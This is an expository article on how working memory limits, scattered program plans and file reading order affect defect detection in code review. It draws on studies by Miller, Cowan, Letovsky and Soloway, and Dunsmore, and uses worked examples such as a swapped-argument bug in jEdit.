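# Working memory, scattered defects and reading order in code review

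## What does a reviewer have to keep in mind while reading a change?

In code review, developers read and check source code that someone else wrote. Software teams use it to find defects before merging new code, to spread knowledge of the code and to keep it easy to maintain. Some defects are visible in a single line, but a reviewer can find others only by combining facts from distant parts of the code. Researchers call these delocalized defects, a term that has its roots in program comprehension studies of the 1980s. To find one, a reviewer usually has to remember details from one part of the code while reading another, and people can hold only a few such details in memory.

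### Change-based review

Early code reviews were inspections, which teams held in person or worked through with a checklist. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli write in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that the dominant style today is change-based review. A developer edits a program, often in several files, and submits all the edits together as one code change. On GitHub, such a submission is a pull request. A colleague then reads the edited places and a few lines around them, and reads more of the program only if something calls for a closer look. A change part is a piece of the change that the colleague reads as a unit, such as an edited method or a block of changed lines.

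The review tool displays the change as a series of before-and-after views called diffs, commonly with the old code on the left and the new code on the right. The reviewer scrolls through them and comments on lines that look wrong. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends taking one file at a time and marking each finished file as "Viewed" before approving the pull request or requesting changes. Marking a file as viewed also collapses it, so the reviewer then has to remember anything they need from that file or open it again.

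The popular review tools GitHub and Gerrit typically sort files alphabetically by path, which is the file's name and the folders that contain it. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) gives the example of a change to a login page, a button and a file of shared helper functions. The reviewer sees `core/utils.js` first, then `src/auth/login.js`, then `src/ui/button.js`. This order is predictable, but it depends on how somebody named the folders. If the login page calls a helper function, the reviewer has to notice the connection without help from the tool.

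A review can be measured by its effectiveness, the share of all defects present that the reviewer finds, and its efficiency, the number of defects found per hour. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a change with three defects and finds two has an effectiveness of 67% and an efficiency of twelve defects per hour. If the same reviewer spends another twenty minutes and finds the third, effectiveness rises to 100% and efficiency falls to six defects per hour. Researchers generally expect this trade-off between speed and thoroughness, so either measure alone can be misleading. Calculating effectiveness also requires knowing how many defects there were to find. Experimenters plant defects in the code themselves for this reason, but a team at work rarely knows the total.

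### Working memory and chunks

Working memory holds a few items for a short time while a person uses them in thought. Readers use it to work out which earlier word a pronoun refers to, and reviewers use it in much the same way to connect a name in one file with its meaning in another.

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) gives the best-known estimate of the size of working memory. It reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and repeated it at once. They could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five short English words. A word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about ten times as much information as a binary digit, so if memory had a fixed capacity for information, people would have repeated only about one word instead of five. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, where a chunk is a group of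 things a person has learned to treat as one item.

Chunks can grow with practice. A beginner in Morse code hears each dot and dash separately, then learns to hear letters, then words, then whole phrases. Miller also describes a psychologist, Sidney Smith, who trained himself to convert groups of binary digits into ordinary numbers (101 becomes 5, 000 becomes 0). With practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. He was still remembering only around a dozen items, but each now stood for several digits. Programmers presumably gain from experience in a similar way. Someone who has often seen one line remove an item from a list and the next line put it back elsewhere can remember "moves an item" instead of the two lines.

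Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller's seven was a rough estimate that included help from grouping and silent rehearsal. When an experiment blocks both, people hold three to five chunks, about four on average. Most people can't hold the twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" until they notice the four chunks FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. But Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list studies with averages between six and seven. When they compared a task behind the higher estimates with one behind the lower, the results differed by about one unit. They argue that the procedure a person is carrying out takes up one unit, which Cowan's method doesn't count. The difference between four and seven matters little for code review, since even a modest change contains dozens of names, values and conditions.

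### Tracing a program in the head

A short Python program from *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) lets readers experience the limit of working memory for themselves. Tracing a program means working out what it does with particular values without running it. The first two lines define a function `f` that takes three inputs and returns a result. The task is to say what the last line prints without writing anything down.

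```
1  def f(x, r, q):
2      return r - q + x
3  q = 1 + 4
4  e = 8 - q
5  print(f(q, e, f(3, 5, e)))
```

Line 3 sets `q` to 5 and line 4 sets `e` to 3. Line 5 has one call to `f` inside another, and the inner call runs first. In the inner call, `x` is 3, `r` is 5 and `q` is 3, so the result is 5 − 3 + 3 = 5. In the outer call, `x` is 5, `r` is 3 and `q` is 5, and the program prints 3. The arithmetic is easy, but most people have to look back at least once to check what `e` was or which input came second. The name `q` makes this harder because it stands for 5 outside the function and for 3 during the inner call.

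Crichton and colleagues ran four small experiments on this kind of task, each with 15 participants recruited online who could already trace simple Python. In the first, participants saw ten pairs such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to supply the values. They recalled about seven on average, and using common nouns instead of letters as names made no significant difference. That is more than Cowan's four, but participants could rehearse or group the pairs. Individuals differed widely, and a third averaged nine or more.

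The second experiment is closer to reading code. Participants saw a program one line at a time, computed each new value from earlier ones, and could not go back. On average they went wrong at about the eighth line. Of 101 wrong answers, 53 matched what a person would get by swapping the values of two variables, such as using the value of `t` where the line contained `b`. The other 48 looked like arithmetic slips. This sorting is imperfect, because the more variables a program has, the more wrong answers a swap could explain. Still, the typical arithmetic slip came around line 3 or 4, and the typical swap around line 7, when there was much more to remember.

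Memory research outside programming supports the same conclusion. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed students lists of two to eight words and asked which word had been in a given position. They made more errors on longer lists, and nearly all the additional errors were words from the right list in the wrong place. They seldom chose a word that wasn't on the list. In Oberauer's account, a growing load impairs memory for bindings, the links between an item and its place or role. A person under load may remember that there were two values called `from` and `to` but be unsure which came first.

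In the last two experiments by Crichton and colleagues, participants could look back freely but saw only one line or one function at a time. With straight-line programs, people started from the top in 45% of the trials. In the other 55% they started from the bottom and looked up each value when they needed it. Starting from the bottom saves remembering values in advance, but people who did it went back more often to lines they had already seen, apparently because they lost track of where they were in the calculation. Reading from the top no longer had this advantage when the program consisted of separate functions, which resemble the separate parts of a code change. All these programs contained only small whole numbers and solved no recognisable problem, so an experienced programmer had no familiar patterns to use as chunks. Reviewers also seldom compute exact values. The experiments are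 therefore better evidence for the kind of mistake people make than for how many facts a reviewer can remember while reading real code.

### Mental load and cognitive load

The same change can exhaust one reviewer and hardly trouble another. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, distinguish mental load from cognitive load. Mental load is the demand that comes from a task and its surroundings, whoever does it, so a more complex maze has a higher mental load for everybody. Cognitive load is the demand that the task places on a particular person, which also depends on what that person knows, how much working memory they have and how hard they try. Adding long numbers in the head has the same mental load for a young child and an older student, but with equal effort the student can manage longer numbers.

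A person can do just as well under a higher mental load by trying harder, but this raises their cognitive load. A person given a difficult maze and an easy one can also give up on the difficult one and put all their effort into the easy one. A reviewer who skims a hard change may therefore feel less strain than one who reads an easy change carefully. Splitting a change into smaller ones, or showing its parts in a more sensible order, reduces mental load. Choosing a reviewer who already knows the code reduces cognitive load but doesn't change the mental load.

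### A swapped pair of arguments

A small change to jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers, shows what this means in practice. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli used it as the warm-up task in a 2017 experiment on working memory and review, published in 2019 as *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*. The change lets users rearrange the columns in the editor's file browser. It has three parts in two files, and the reviewer sees 31 lines of new code containing three defects.

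The first part only switches a setting from `false` to `true`, so that the table allows users to drag its columns. The second part is a new method, `columnMoved`, which updates the program's own list of columns after a move:

```
VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java

275  protected void columnMoved(int from, int to) {
276      if (from == to)
277          return;
278      if (from < 1 || from >= getColumnCount())
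279          return;
280      if (to < 1 || to >= getColumnCount())
281          return;
282      ExtendedAttribute ea = extAttrs.remove(from - 1);
283      extAttrs.add(to - 1, ea);
284  }
```

The method receives the column's old and new positions as whole numbers. If they are equal, or if either is out of range, it stops (`||` means "or"). Otherwise it removes the entry at the old position from the list `extAttrs` and inserts it at the new one.

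The third part, in the other file, runs when the user has moved a column, and it calls the method above:

```
VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java

578  public void columnMoved(TableColumnModelEvent e) {
579      ((VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel)getModel()).columnMoved(
580              e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
581  }
```

Line 580 passes the new position first and the old position second, but the method takes them in the opposite order. Both are whole numbers, so the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, does not report an error. If the list is A, B, C, D, E and the user moves the second column to the fourth place, the correct result is A, C, D, B, E. With the arguments swapped, the method moves D to second place, which gives A, D, B, C, E. If the column moves by only one place, both versions give the same list, so a quick trial with neighbouring columns would not reveal the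 mistake.

To see the swap, a reviewer needs to know that the method takes the old position first and the new one second, that the call passes the new position first, and that the call goes to the method in the other file, even though the method around it is also named `columnMoved`. Anyone's working memory can hold that many facts. But between reading one part and the other, the reviewer has to remember the order of two similar names, the sort of binding that gave Oberauer's students trouble, and has probably been thinking about ranges and lists in the meantime. Someone who reads only line 580 might find it odd that "to" comes before "from", but would still need the definition on line 275 to confirm the error.

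The other two defects are on lines 278 and 280. Each check rejects position 0, as though the columns were numbered from 1, but also rejects a position equal to the number of columns, as though they were numbered from 0. Both halves of the condition are on the same line, so a reviewer can notice the contradiction without looking outside the method, though they may want to look up how `getColumnCount()` counts before proposing a correction. Baum and colleagues therefore class these two defects as local and the swap as delocalized.

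In their review tool, as in most others, the reviewer didn't have to rely on memory. All three parts were on one page, so the reviewer could scroll up to check the order of the inputs. Scrolling helps a reviewer who already suspects the call or who habitually compares every call with its definition, but a reviewer who wrongly believes they remember the order has no reason to look. Sorting the files alphabetically by path would make this case somewhat harder, because the reviewer would read the call in `VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java` before the definition in `VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java`, with nothing yet to compare it with.

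## Why do readers misunderstand code when one idea is scattered across it?

Three decades before the jEdit experiment, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) saw programmers miss connections between distant pieces of code. *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* reports that maintainers, who usually work under time pressure, often study only the part of a program they intend to change. If that part interacts with distant code and neither the program nor its documentation mentions the connection, they guess, and a sensible guess can be wrong.

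### Goals and plans

In Letovsky and Soloway's model, understanding a program means working out the intentions behind its code. They call an intention a goal and a technique for achieving it a plan. Someone whose goal is to add up a series of numbers can use the plan of setting a total to zero and adding each number as it comes in. The writer of a program turns goals into plans and plans into lines of code, and the reader has to work backwards. In Fortran, the plan for a running total looks like this:

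```
      Total = 0
10    READ(10, *, END = 100) New
      Total = Total + New
      GOTO 10
```

The second line reads the next number, or jumps to the line labelled 100 when no numbers are left. The last line goes back to the second. An experienced reader can recognise the plan from `Total = Total + New` and understand the other lines as parts of that plan, so a familiar plan is a chunk in Miller's sense.

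Some of the evidence that programmers think in plans comes from a 1984 experiment by Soloway and Kate Ehrlich, reviewed in Détienne's *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990). Participants saw programs with one line missing and filled in the line they thought belonged there. Experts did better than novices, but they lost more of their accuracy when a program departed from the usual plans, and they tended to supply the line the usual plan would have contained. Results from a 1987 study by Nancy Pennington fit less well. After reading a short program, programmers answered questions about its order of execution faster and more accurately than questions about its purpose. Détienne considers the two accounts compatible, since readers use different knowledge for different languages and tasks. After Pennington's participants modified a program, they understood its purpose better and its order of execution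 apparently less well.

A delocalized plan is one whose lines are in distant parts of a program. Letovsky and Soloway give the example of a line `IREC = 0` and, much further on, a line that prints "Record not found." if `IREC` is 0. A reader who sees the two lines together can tell what the first is for. Programmers who see only the first usually guess its purpose from the surrounding code, the documentation and the variable's name, rather than suspending judgement or looking for the rest of the plan. Letovsky and Soloway's central claim is that readers are therefore less likely to recognise a plan correctly when its lines are far apart. Such plans are common, because even a simple counter often starts at zero in one place and goes up in another. Object-oriented languages scatter plans further by dividing a program into many small objects.

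### A restore command for a personnel database

Letovsky and Soloway videotaped six professional programmers as they added a feature to an unfamiliar program. Four were experts with 3 to 20 years of experience, and two were junior maintainers with less than three. The program managed a small database of names, addresses and phone numbers, and consisted of about 300 lines of Fortran 77 in 15 routines. Its documentation included an overview, a description of every routine and its variables, a chart of which routine calls which, a description of the database file and a sample session. Some participants remarked that the documentation was better than average.

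The task was to let users restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. As they worked, the programmers explained aloud what they were looking at and why, and an interviewer prompted them when they fell silent. Three of the six finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

One of them wrote the new `RESTORE` routine by adapting the existing `DELETE` routine, a common strategy in the study. In `DELETE` he came across a line he did not understand:

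```
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1
```

The documentation told him that `NCHNGE` holds the number of changes to the database in the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line into `RESTORE` as it was. The program's reason for counting changes was in the main routine, which he was not looking at:

```
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB( ... )
```

Here `.NE.` means "is not equal to", and `PUTDB` writes the database to its file. At the end of a session, the program saves the database only if something has changed. Suppose a user deletes one record, restores it and quits. The database is then the same as it was at the start, so it does not need saving. If `RESTORE` subtracted one from the counter, the counter would return to 0 and the program would skip the save. With the copied line, the counter reaches 2 and the program writes an identical file. The guess was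 consistent with the documentation and the ordinary meaning of "change", and nothing in `DELETE` contradicted it.

Letovsky and Soloway explain this failure by distinguishing a variable's role from its goal. The role is what the variable holds, here the number of changes. The goal is what the program needs it for, here deciding whether to save the file. The documentation gave only the role. Letovsky and Soloway recommend documenting both, and believe one added line about the goal would have prevented the mistake.

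The second case concerns the end of the `DELETE` routine:

```
STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
IREC = 0
RETURN
```

`IREC` is a pointer, a number that gives the position of the current record in the database. The first line marks that record as deleted without removing it. The second line visibly puzzled four of the six programmers, who scratched their heads, for instance, or asked why anyone had done that. The other two may have been confused without showing it. One programmer followed the value of `IREC` forward through the program until he found out what the line achieved. Another, more experienced programmer explained it immediately. The documentation says that `IREC` is 0 if no such record exists, so the pointer ought to be 0 after a deletion.

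The real reason for setting `IREC` to 0 was in the part of the program that searches for records. If a user gives two commands in a row for the same person, the program saves time by reusing the old pointer instead of searching again. After a deletion, this shortcut would let the next command work on a deleted record, and setting `IREC` to 0 prevents that. But `RESTORE` has to work on a deleted record, and users may well give that command straight after deleting something by mistake. In the experienced programmer's version, the program then had to search again for the record it had just found and deleted.

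The difficulty came from one unusual update to `IREC`. Documenting the variable's goal would not have helped, because everybody could see that the program uses it to reach the current record. Letovsky and Soloway call an update normal if it keeps a variable's value in line with its role, and non-normal if it serves some other purpose. They recommend leaving normal updates without comment and explaining each non-normal one where it occurs. Here, the comment would explain that the zero stops the search from reusing the record. Banning non-normal updates would be stricter, and much of the strength of several schools of programming comes from limiting such distant effects. Letovsky and Soloway accept this approach, but they wanted to help people who have to maintain code as they find it.

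### Redundant code that nobody noticed

Both of these mistakes made the program do unnecessary work, but the original program already contained some unnecessary code. At the end of each command, it saves the pointer `IREC` in a second variable, `OLDREC`. If the next command is for the same person, it copies `OLDREC` back into `IREC`. Nothing has changed `IREC` in the meantime, so the copy has no effect, and the program could do the same job with three fewer lines and two fewer variables. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed this. Participants who noticed similar redundancies were often annoyed and wanted to rewrite the code, although one could defend the extra lines as easier to read.

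The other example is a pair of checks. The program keeps the database in an array with room for a fixed number of records. The routine that creates records does not add one when the array is full. The routine that reads the file at the start of a session also checks that the file does not hold too many records. The first check keeps the database within the limit, so the file can never exceed it and the second check is redundant. Neither the program's author nor any of the readers noticed this. The example is less convincing than the others because the second check becomes useful if another program writes to the file or somebody reduces the limit, so many programmers would deliberately keep it.

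In both cases each piece of code looked reasonable on its own, and readers assumed that it did something essential. Letovsky and Soloway argue that this assumption makes maintenance irreversible, because programmers keep adding code but seldom dare to remove any. They propose arranging documentation by plan instead of by routine. For example, an entry on preventing overflow would list every place where the number of records can grow, so a reader would see the two checks together. They think a fully satisfactory way to do this will have to wait for automated tools.

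### What six recordings can establish

Thinking-aloud studies take so long to analyse that they nearly always have few participants, who may be unusual. The recordings are mostly talk, which is hard to turn into numbers. Letovsky and Soloway acknowledge both limits. Six people are enough to show that professionals make these mistakes even with good documentation, and the recordings show the reasoning behind a mistake, which a count of errors would not. But the study gives little evidence of how common the mistakes are, and Letovsky and Soloway chose the four cases as illustrations.

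The study also had no comparison group. Nobody read a version of the program in which the lines of each plan were close together, so the study did not test its central claim that distance makes a plan harder to recognise. Letovsky and Soloway themselves blame the combination of readers' habit of interpreting code by its surroundings and the lack of documentation about distant connections. A comment next to `IREC = 0` might have prevented the misunderstanding without moving any lines. Better evidence that arrangement matters comes from a 1976 experiment by Ben Shneiderman, which Détienne also reviews. Experts remembered programs better than novices when the lines were in their proper order, but not when they were in disorder. However, disorder on that scale breaks up every plan at once, while a delocalized plan usually sits in a program that is otherwise in good order.

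### Does it help to document the plan?

Letovsky and Soloway intended to test whether their kind of documentation improves maintenance. Two years later, Soloway, Pinto and colleagues (1988), in *Designing Documentation to Compensate for Delocalized Plans*, returned to the question of where to put the explanations. According to Cooper (2010), in *Empirical Investigations Supporting an Extensible, Theoretical Approach to Understanding Software Inspections*, they proposed putting documentation wherever a reader would otherwise have to go to another part of the code, possibly without any sign that there is something to look for. This placement matters because, as Cooper notes, readers often do not realise that a plan has other parts. A separate list of plans helps only those who think to consult it. However, a team that explains a plan in several places has to correct several comments whenever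 the plan changes.

In *Two Controlled Experiments Assessing the Usefulness of Design Pattern Information During Program Maintenance*, Prechelt, Unger and colleagues (1997) later tested similar documentation, in this case of design patterns, which are proven solutions to common design problems and usually involve several parts of a program. In all, 96 students in Karlsruhe and St. Louis modified two programs of about 360 to 560 lines that already had thorough comments. For one of the two programs, each student also received 10 to 22 extra lines that named the design patterns and marked where they occurred.

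The extra comments helped, but unevenly. In Karlsruhe, where students wrote their answers on paper, 15 of 38 students with the comments completely solved the main task on one program, compared with 7 of 36 without them. Average scores differed much less, at 11.1 and 10.4 out of 15. On the other program, the averages were nearly the same. In St. Louis, where students worked at computers and could test their solutions, the comments made no clear difference to correctness on the first program, but students who had them took 52 minutes on average, compared with 68 for those without them. Only 16 students completed that task, so the time saving is uncertain.

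*Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (Neumüller, Raschke and Tichy, 2025) tested even shorter comments. Its 56 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, answered questions about a Java program for a supermarket chain and repaired faults in it. Half of them saw labels that named an algorithm and linked to its Wikipedia article. One label was above a method that measures how different two pieces of text are, a purpose that is hard to guess from its loops and arrays. The labels raised the median comprehension score by about 23% and did not affect the time taken. These experiments support the advice to write down what code is for. They did not vary how far apart the related lines were, so we cannot tell from them whether such comments help more when a plan is scattered.

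### The cost of checking

Letovsky and Soloway believe people are most likely to leave a guess unchecked when checking would take a lot of effort, the guess is plausible and the matter seems unimportant. The programmer's guess about the change counter met all three conditions. He would have had to interrupt his work to look through other routines, the documentation appeared to support his guess, and the question concerned a single line that only counted something. The jEdit call fits too, since its definition is in another file, its two arguments have sensible names and the feature only moves columns. However, Letovsky and Soloway did not vary the three conditions to measure their effects.

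Letovsky and Soloway considered forbidding guesses altogether, as the strictest advocates of structured programming did. Programmers would write a proof of correctness alongside the code, and maintainers would read both. They object that a proof describes the values in a program but not the intentions behind them. Next to `IREC = 0`, it would state the obvious fact that `IREC` is now 0. They add that people rely on plausible assumptions to understand anything, including ordinary conversation, and are unreliable at strict deduction even with training. Reading proofs would also slow down every change, for a benefit that programmers can't easily see.

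Programmers would also guess much less if they read the whole program first. Koenemann (1991) describes a study by Littman and colleagues in which some programmers systematically traced data and control between subroutines, while others looked things up only as needed. Détienne considers tracing the most effective approach because it keeps people from changing one part without considering its effect on the rest. But Cooper points out that nobody can read everything this way except in the smallest systems.

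Letovsky and Soloway therefore wanted to make checking so easy that readers would do it routinely, for example with a tool that shows where the program uses a value. They distinguish the effort of starting such a tool from the effort of finding an answer in its output. If the tool prints reams of paper, programmers may prefer to risk an occasional wrong guess. An experiment from 2000 by Kim and colleagues, which Cooper summarises, supports the idea that people check more when checking is easier. Participants studied a system through one of two sets of diagrams that contained the same information. Those whose diagrams were easier to connect switched between them more often, formed and refined more hypotheses, and understood the system better.

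In this account, guessing and the effort of checking matter at least as much as memory. The programmer who copied the counter had never seen how the program used it, so he could not have forgotten the line in the main routine. More working memory would have helped him only if he had read both places, or if it had made the search feel easier. Expertise can even make some errors harder to detect. In a debugging study from 1984, Détienne found that experts had trouble detecting some errors because they strongly expected the correct value and did not check whether it was there. She adds that this is more likely when people read their own programs, so a reviewer who did not write the change has one advantage over its author.

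## What is a delocalized defect, and can a way of reading expose it?

Letovsky and Soloway watched people change a program, but reviewers who only read one can guess wrongly in the same way and may miss a defect as a result. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes three experiments on this problem. Dunsmore ran them at the University of Strathclyde with his supervisors, Marc Roper and Murray Wood. They first looked at which defects readers miss most often, then tested whether readers find more of them by following a set procedure.

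A delocalized defect is one that a reader can find, or find easily, only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Researchers have distinguished delocalized from local defects in different ways, which affects what their results mean.

### Which defects do readers miss?

All three experiments used Java, an object-oriented language, in which programs consist of classes. Each class describes one kind of object, such as a person or a reservation, and contains its data and methods.

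The first experiment began with 47 third-year students who had spent twelve weeks designing and writing a library system. They then inspected about 200 lines of code that their lecturer had added so that users could reserve videos. They read it on paper for up to two hours, in whatever way they liked. Dunsmore prepared two versions of the code with ten defects each and gave one version to each half of the class. On average, the 41 students who stayed to the end found between six and seven of their ten defects in just under 80 minutes.

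Discovery rates varied widely around these averages. Among readers who had the chance to find each defect, the rate was 100% for two of the 20 defects and between 67% and 94% for another ten. The other eight had rates of 50%, 50%, 48%, 48%, 42%, 33%, 0% and 0%. Dunsmore marked nine defects that a reader could fully understand only with information from outside the 200 lines. Six of these were among the eight hardest to find. The average discovery rate was 51% for the nine and 76% for the other eleven.

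One of the hard defects was in a method called `purge`, which should remove reservations that are out of date:

```
if (today.after((Reservation)reservations.elementAt(i)))
```

The method `after` compares two dates, but this line gives it a whole reservation instead of the reservation's date. The code still compiles, because `after` accepts an object of any class. To see the mistake, a reader needs to know what `after` expects, what `elementAt` returns and that `getDate` returns a reservation's date. None of this is in `purge`. Half of the students who had this defect in their code found it.

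Nobody in either group noticed that the code removed items from a list while stepping through it. When a program removes the third item, the fourth moves into third place. The loop then goes on to the fourth place and skips the item that moved. A reader can spot this defect only by knowing how Java's list class renumbers its contents.

The three easier defects among the nine show that a reader can sometimes find a defect without the distant information. Two of them contradicted the class diagram and what the students already knew about libraries. A reader could guess the third by making reasonable assumptions about the method it was in. Guessing is therefore not always harmful, because a defect that conflicts with a correct guess can be easy to find.

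To check his conclusion with professionals, Dunsmore sent a survey to software companies and posted it in two online newsgroups. Of the 13 people who replied, 12 said they had problems with defects when the necessary information was spread over several classes, and 10 named inheritance. Nobody selected defects that a reader could identify from a single method. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent the industry, but their answers agree with the students' results.

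The pattern in the students' results is only suggestive. Dunsmore looked for it after seeing the discovery rates, by describing each defect with keywords and searching for regularities with a data-mining program. The hard defects also had other things in common, such as the use of Java's standard library, so students may have missed them because they didn't know the library well rather than because the relevant facts were far apart.

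### Why object-oriented programs scatter information

Dunsmore explains the scattering with a short method that should report whether a person with a certain email address is a registered user. The version below does the same as his, with clearer names and one long line split in two:

```
public boolean isRegistered(String email) {
    boolean found = false;
    for (int n = 0; n < theUsers.size() & !found; n++) {
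        Person user = (Person) theUsers.elementAt(n);
        if (user.getEmail().equals(email))
            found = false;
    }
    return found;
}
```

The loop takes one user at a time from the list `theUsers` and compares that user's address with `email`. It should stop as soon as it finds a match (`!found` means "not found").

To be sure what the fourth and fifth lines do, a reader has to look in several other places. The method `elementAt` comes from `Vector`, a class in Java's standard library. It returns an object without specifying its class, so the programmer has added `(Person)` to treat the object as a `Person`. The reader should check that the list contains only `Person` objects. The method `getEmail` is in the class `Person`. Good object-oriented design favours small methods that pass work on to one another, so in a larger program a reader may have to follow a chain of calls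 to find the code that carries out the task.

The call to `equals` involves inheritance, which lets a class reuse methods from a more general class. Every Java class inherits a version of `equals` that only checks whether two references point to the same object. The `String` class, which represents text, replaces it with a version that compares the characters. The reader can tell which version runs here only by finding out that `getEmail` returns a `String`. In other cases, the method that runs depends on which object is in the list when the program runs, so the reader can't determine it from any single place in the code.

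Tidier design doesn't remove the problem. The Law of Demeter, a design rule, allows a class to call methods only on its immediate neighbours. This reduces the number of classes that depend directly on one another, but Dunsmore points out that the work moves to an extra method in the neighbouring class. Someone who wants to understand it still has just as much to read.

Dunsmore estimates that following every reference could easily turn an inspection of 200 lines into one of about 2,000. He considers this too slow, and too much for one person's short-term memory. But if readers look things up only when they feel the need, they again make unchecked assumptions. He therefore wanted a procedure that makes readers follow the important references once and leaves a short summary, so that nobody has to follow them again.

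### Systematic reading

In systematic reading, somebody first works out which classes depend least on others, and readers inspect those first. Within each class, they start with the methods that depend least on other code, so methods that call only already inspected methods come early and methods that call unread code outside the inspection come last.

For every method, the reader writes a short specification in ordinary language. It describes what the method returns or changes for each possible input, but not how, so it doesn't mention loops or temporary variables. If the reader can't write it without understanding another method, they have to read that method, its documentation or an earlier specification of it. As the inspection of a large program proceeds, more methods have specifications, so following a reference should take less time.

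Applying the procedure to `isRegistered` produces an absurd specification, in which the method returns false whether or not the address belongs to a user. The cause is the sixth line, which should set `found` to true. The example shows how writing a specification forces a reader to notice what code actually does. However, the faulty line is in plain view, and a reader could notice it without knowing anything about `Vector` or `Person`.

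Dunsmore tested systematic reading with a new class of 64 students, who had written a hotel booking system. After dropouts, he analysed the results of 53. The students inspected two additions to the system, one for booking a gym and one for booking conference rooms, each about 200 lines long. Every student read one addition without guidance and, two weeks later, read the other systematically, with 90 minutes each time.

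Systematic readers found slightly more defects in both pieces of code, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the gym code, the average was 3.9 of 13 defects with systematic reading and 3.4 without it. (Dunsmore had planted ten, and the students found three more that he didn't know about.) In the conference room code, the averages were 3.4 and 3.0 of ten. Systematic readers also reported fewer false positives, where correct code is reported as a defect. Since everyone did the unguided reading first, practice could explain these small improvements.

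The techniques differed more on individual defects. Every unguided reader missed the same three delocalized defects, which eight, five and three of the systematic readers found. The unguided readers did better on a different defect, a call that passed its arguments in the wrong order, much like the swapped column positions in jEdit. It was found by 75% of the unguided readers and 32% of the systematic readers.

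The systematic readers had already inspected the method this call refers to. Dunsmore believes they would have noticed the mistake if they had looked back at the method or at their own specification of it. But systematic reading encourages people to keep reading forwards. Between 30% and 40% of systematic readers went through the code only once, and most of the others reread just a few methods. The unguided readers often went through it two or three times and moved around more freely. When definitions come before calls, readers see the information they need in advance, but they still have to remember it or look it up again at the call.

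In the questionnaire, 29 students called writing the specifications time-consuming, and 12 found it difficult to describe code in ordinary language. About 9% of the systematic readers did not finish all the methods in 90 minutes. But 30 students said that writing specifications helped them understand the code or made them read every line.

Systematic reading seemed to help weaker students and hold back stronger ones. Of the nine students who had done worst without guidance, eight improved. Of the twelve who had done best, four did notably worse and the rest did about the same. This comparison is unreliable, because people with an unusually bad first result tend to do better the next time regardless, and people with an unusually good one tend to do worse. Dunsmore later found a similar pattern when he ranked other students by their earlier programming marks, which avoids this problem, but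 that evidence is only a trend line through about 20 students' results.

### A checklist and a use-case technique

Dunsmore next designed two alternatives. The first was a checklist of 18 questions derived from 46 defects in the earlier experiments, 19 of them delocalized. Readers begin with questions about the class as a whole, such as whether it inherits from the right class. They then answer a second group of questions about each method in turn. Does the method use all its parameters? Does each call go to the right method of the right object, with the right values in the right order? Does the method match its specification? The last questions ask whether the class correctly replaces the inherited methods that need to behave differently. These come last because they are easier to answer once the reader knows all the methods.

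The order of the questions is meant to limit what a reader has to keep in mind. Dunsmore follows advice from Watts Humphrey, a writer on software quality, that reviewers should finish all the questions for one method before starting the next. Someone who jumps back and forth loses context and has to rebuild it. But to answer the questions about calls, the reader has to leave the current method and check the calls against their definitions.

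The other alternative starts from use cases, which describe things a person wants to do with the system, such as cancelling a flight booking. The reader first writes down a few scenarios and the expected result of each. For the cancellation, the scenarios could be that it succeeds, that the booking doesn't exist, and that the flight has already left or leaves today. The reader then follows each scenario through a sequence diagram, a chart of which object calls which method and in what order. Whenever the diagram reaches a class under inspection, the reader reads the method's code and records any changes. At the end, they compare the actual result with the expected one.

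In Dunsmore's example, the diagram leads to a method called `isEarlierThanTomorrow`. It should return true for a flight that leaves today or has already left, but its code only checks whether the date is today's. A reader who follows the scenario with a flight that leaves today gets the expected answer, while a reader who chooses a flight that left yesterday sees the method return false and discovers the mistake. Whether a reader finds the defect depends on the details they choose, and methods that no scenario reaches go unread. However, the technique leads readers across class boundaries in the order the program runs.

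### Comparing the three techniques

For the last experiment, Dunsmore divided 69 students into three groups of 23 with similar earlier marks. The students had written an airline booking system and now inspected two classes added to it, again about 200 lines, in 90 minutes. Each group used one technique, after a lecture and two practice sessions. The code contained 14 defects. Dunsmore classed eight of them as delocalized because the information needed to identify them was spread over several classes.

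The percentages for delocalized and local defects in this table are averages of the discovery rates that Dunsmore lists for each defect.

| Technique | Mean number found (of 14) | Delocalized defects found (of 8) | Local defects found (of 6) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 45% | 63% | 72 min |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 46% | 42% | 77 min |
| Use-case | 5.7 | 37% | 46% | 82 min |

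Students with the checklist found the most defects and finished soonest. They found about 6.1 defects per hour, compared with 4.8 for systematic readers and 4.2 for use-case readers. The difference in the number of defects was not significant at the usual 5% level. If the techniques were equally good, chance alone would produce differences this large in about 9% of such experiments. But Dunsmore calculated that groups of 23 gave him only a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so a real advantage could easily have failed to reach significance.

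Dunsmore concluded that the checklist was best overall but that systematic reading was better for delocalized defects. He, Roper and Wood repeated this more cautiously in *Practical Code Inspection Techniques for Object-Oriented Systems* (2003), writing that systematic reading "seems to deal better" with them. The averages give this claim little support, since systematic readers found on average less than 0.1 more delocalized defects each than checklist readers did. Systematic readers did better on the number of defects found by more than 60% of the group, with five of the eight against three for checklist readers, but with a threshold of 50% both groups have five.

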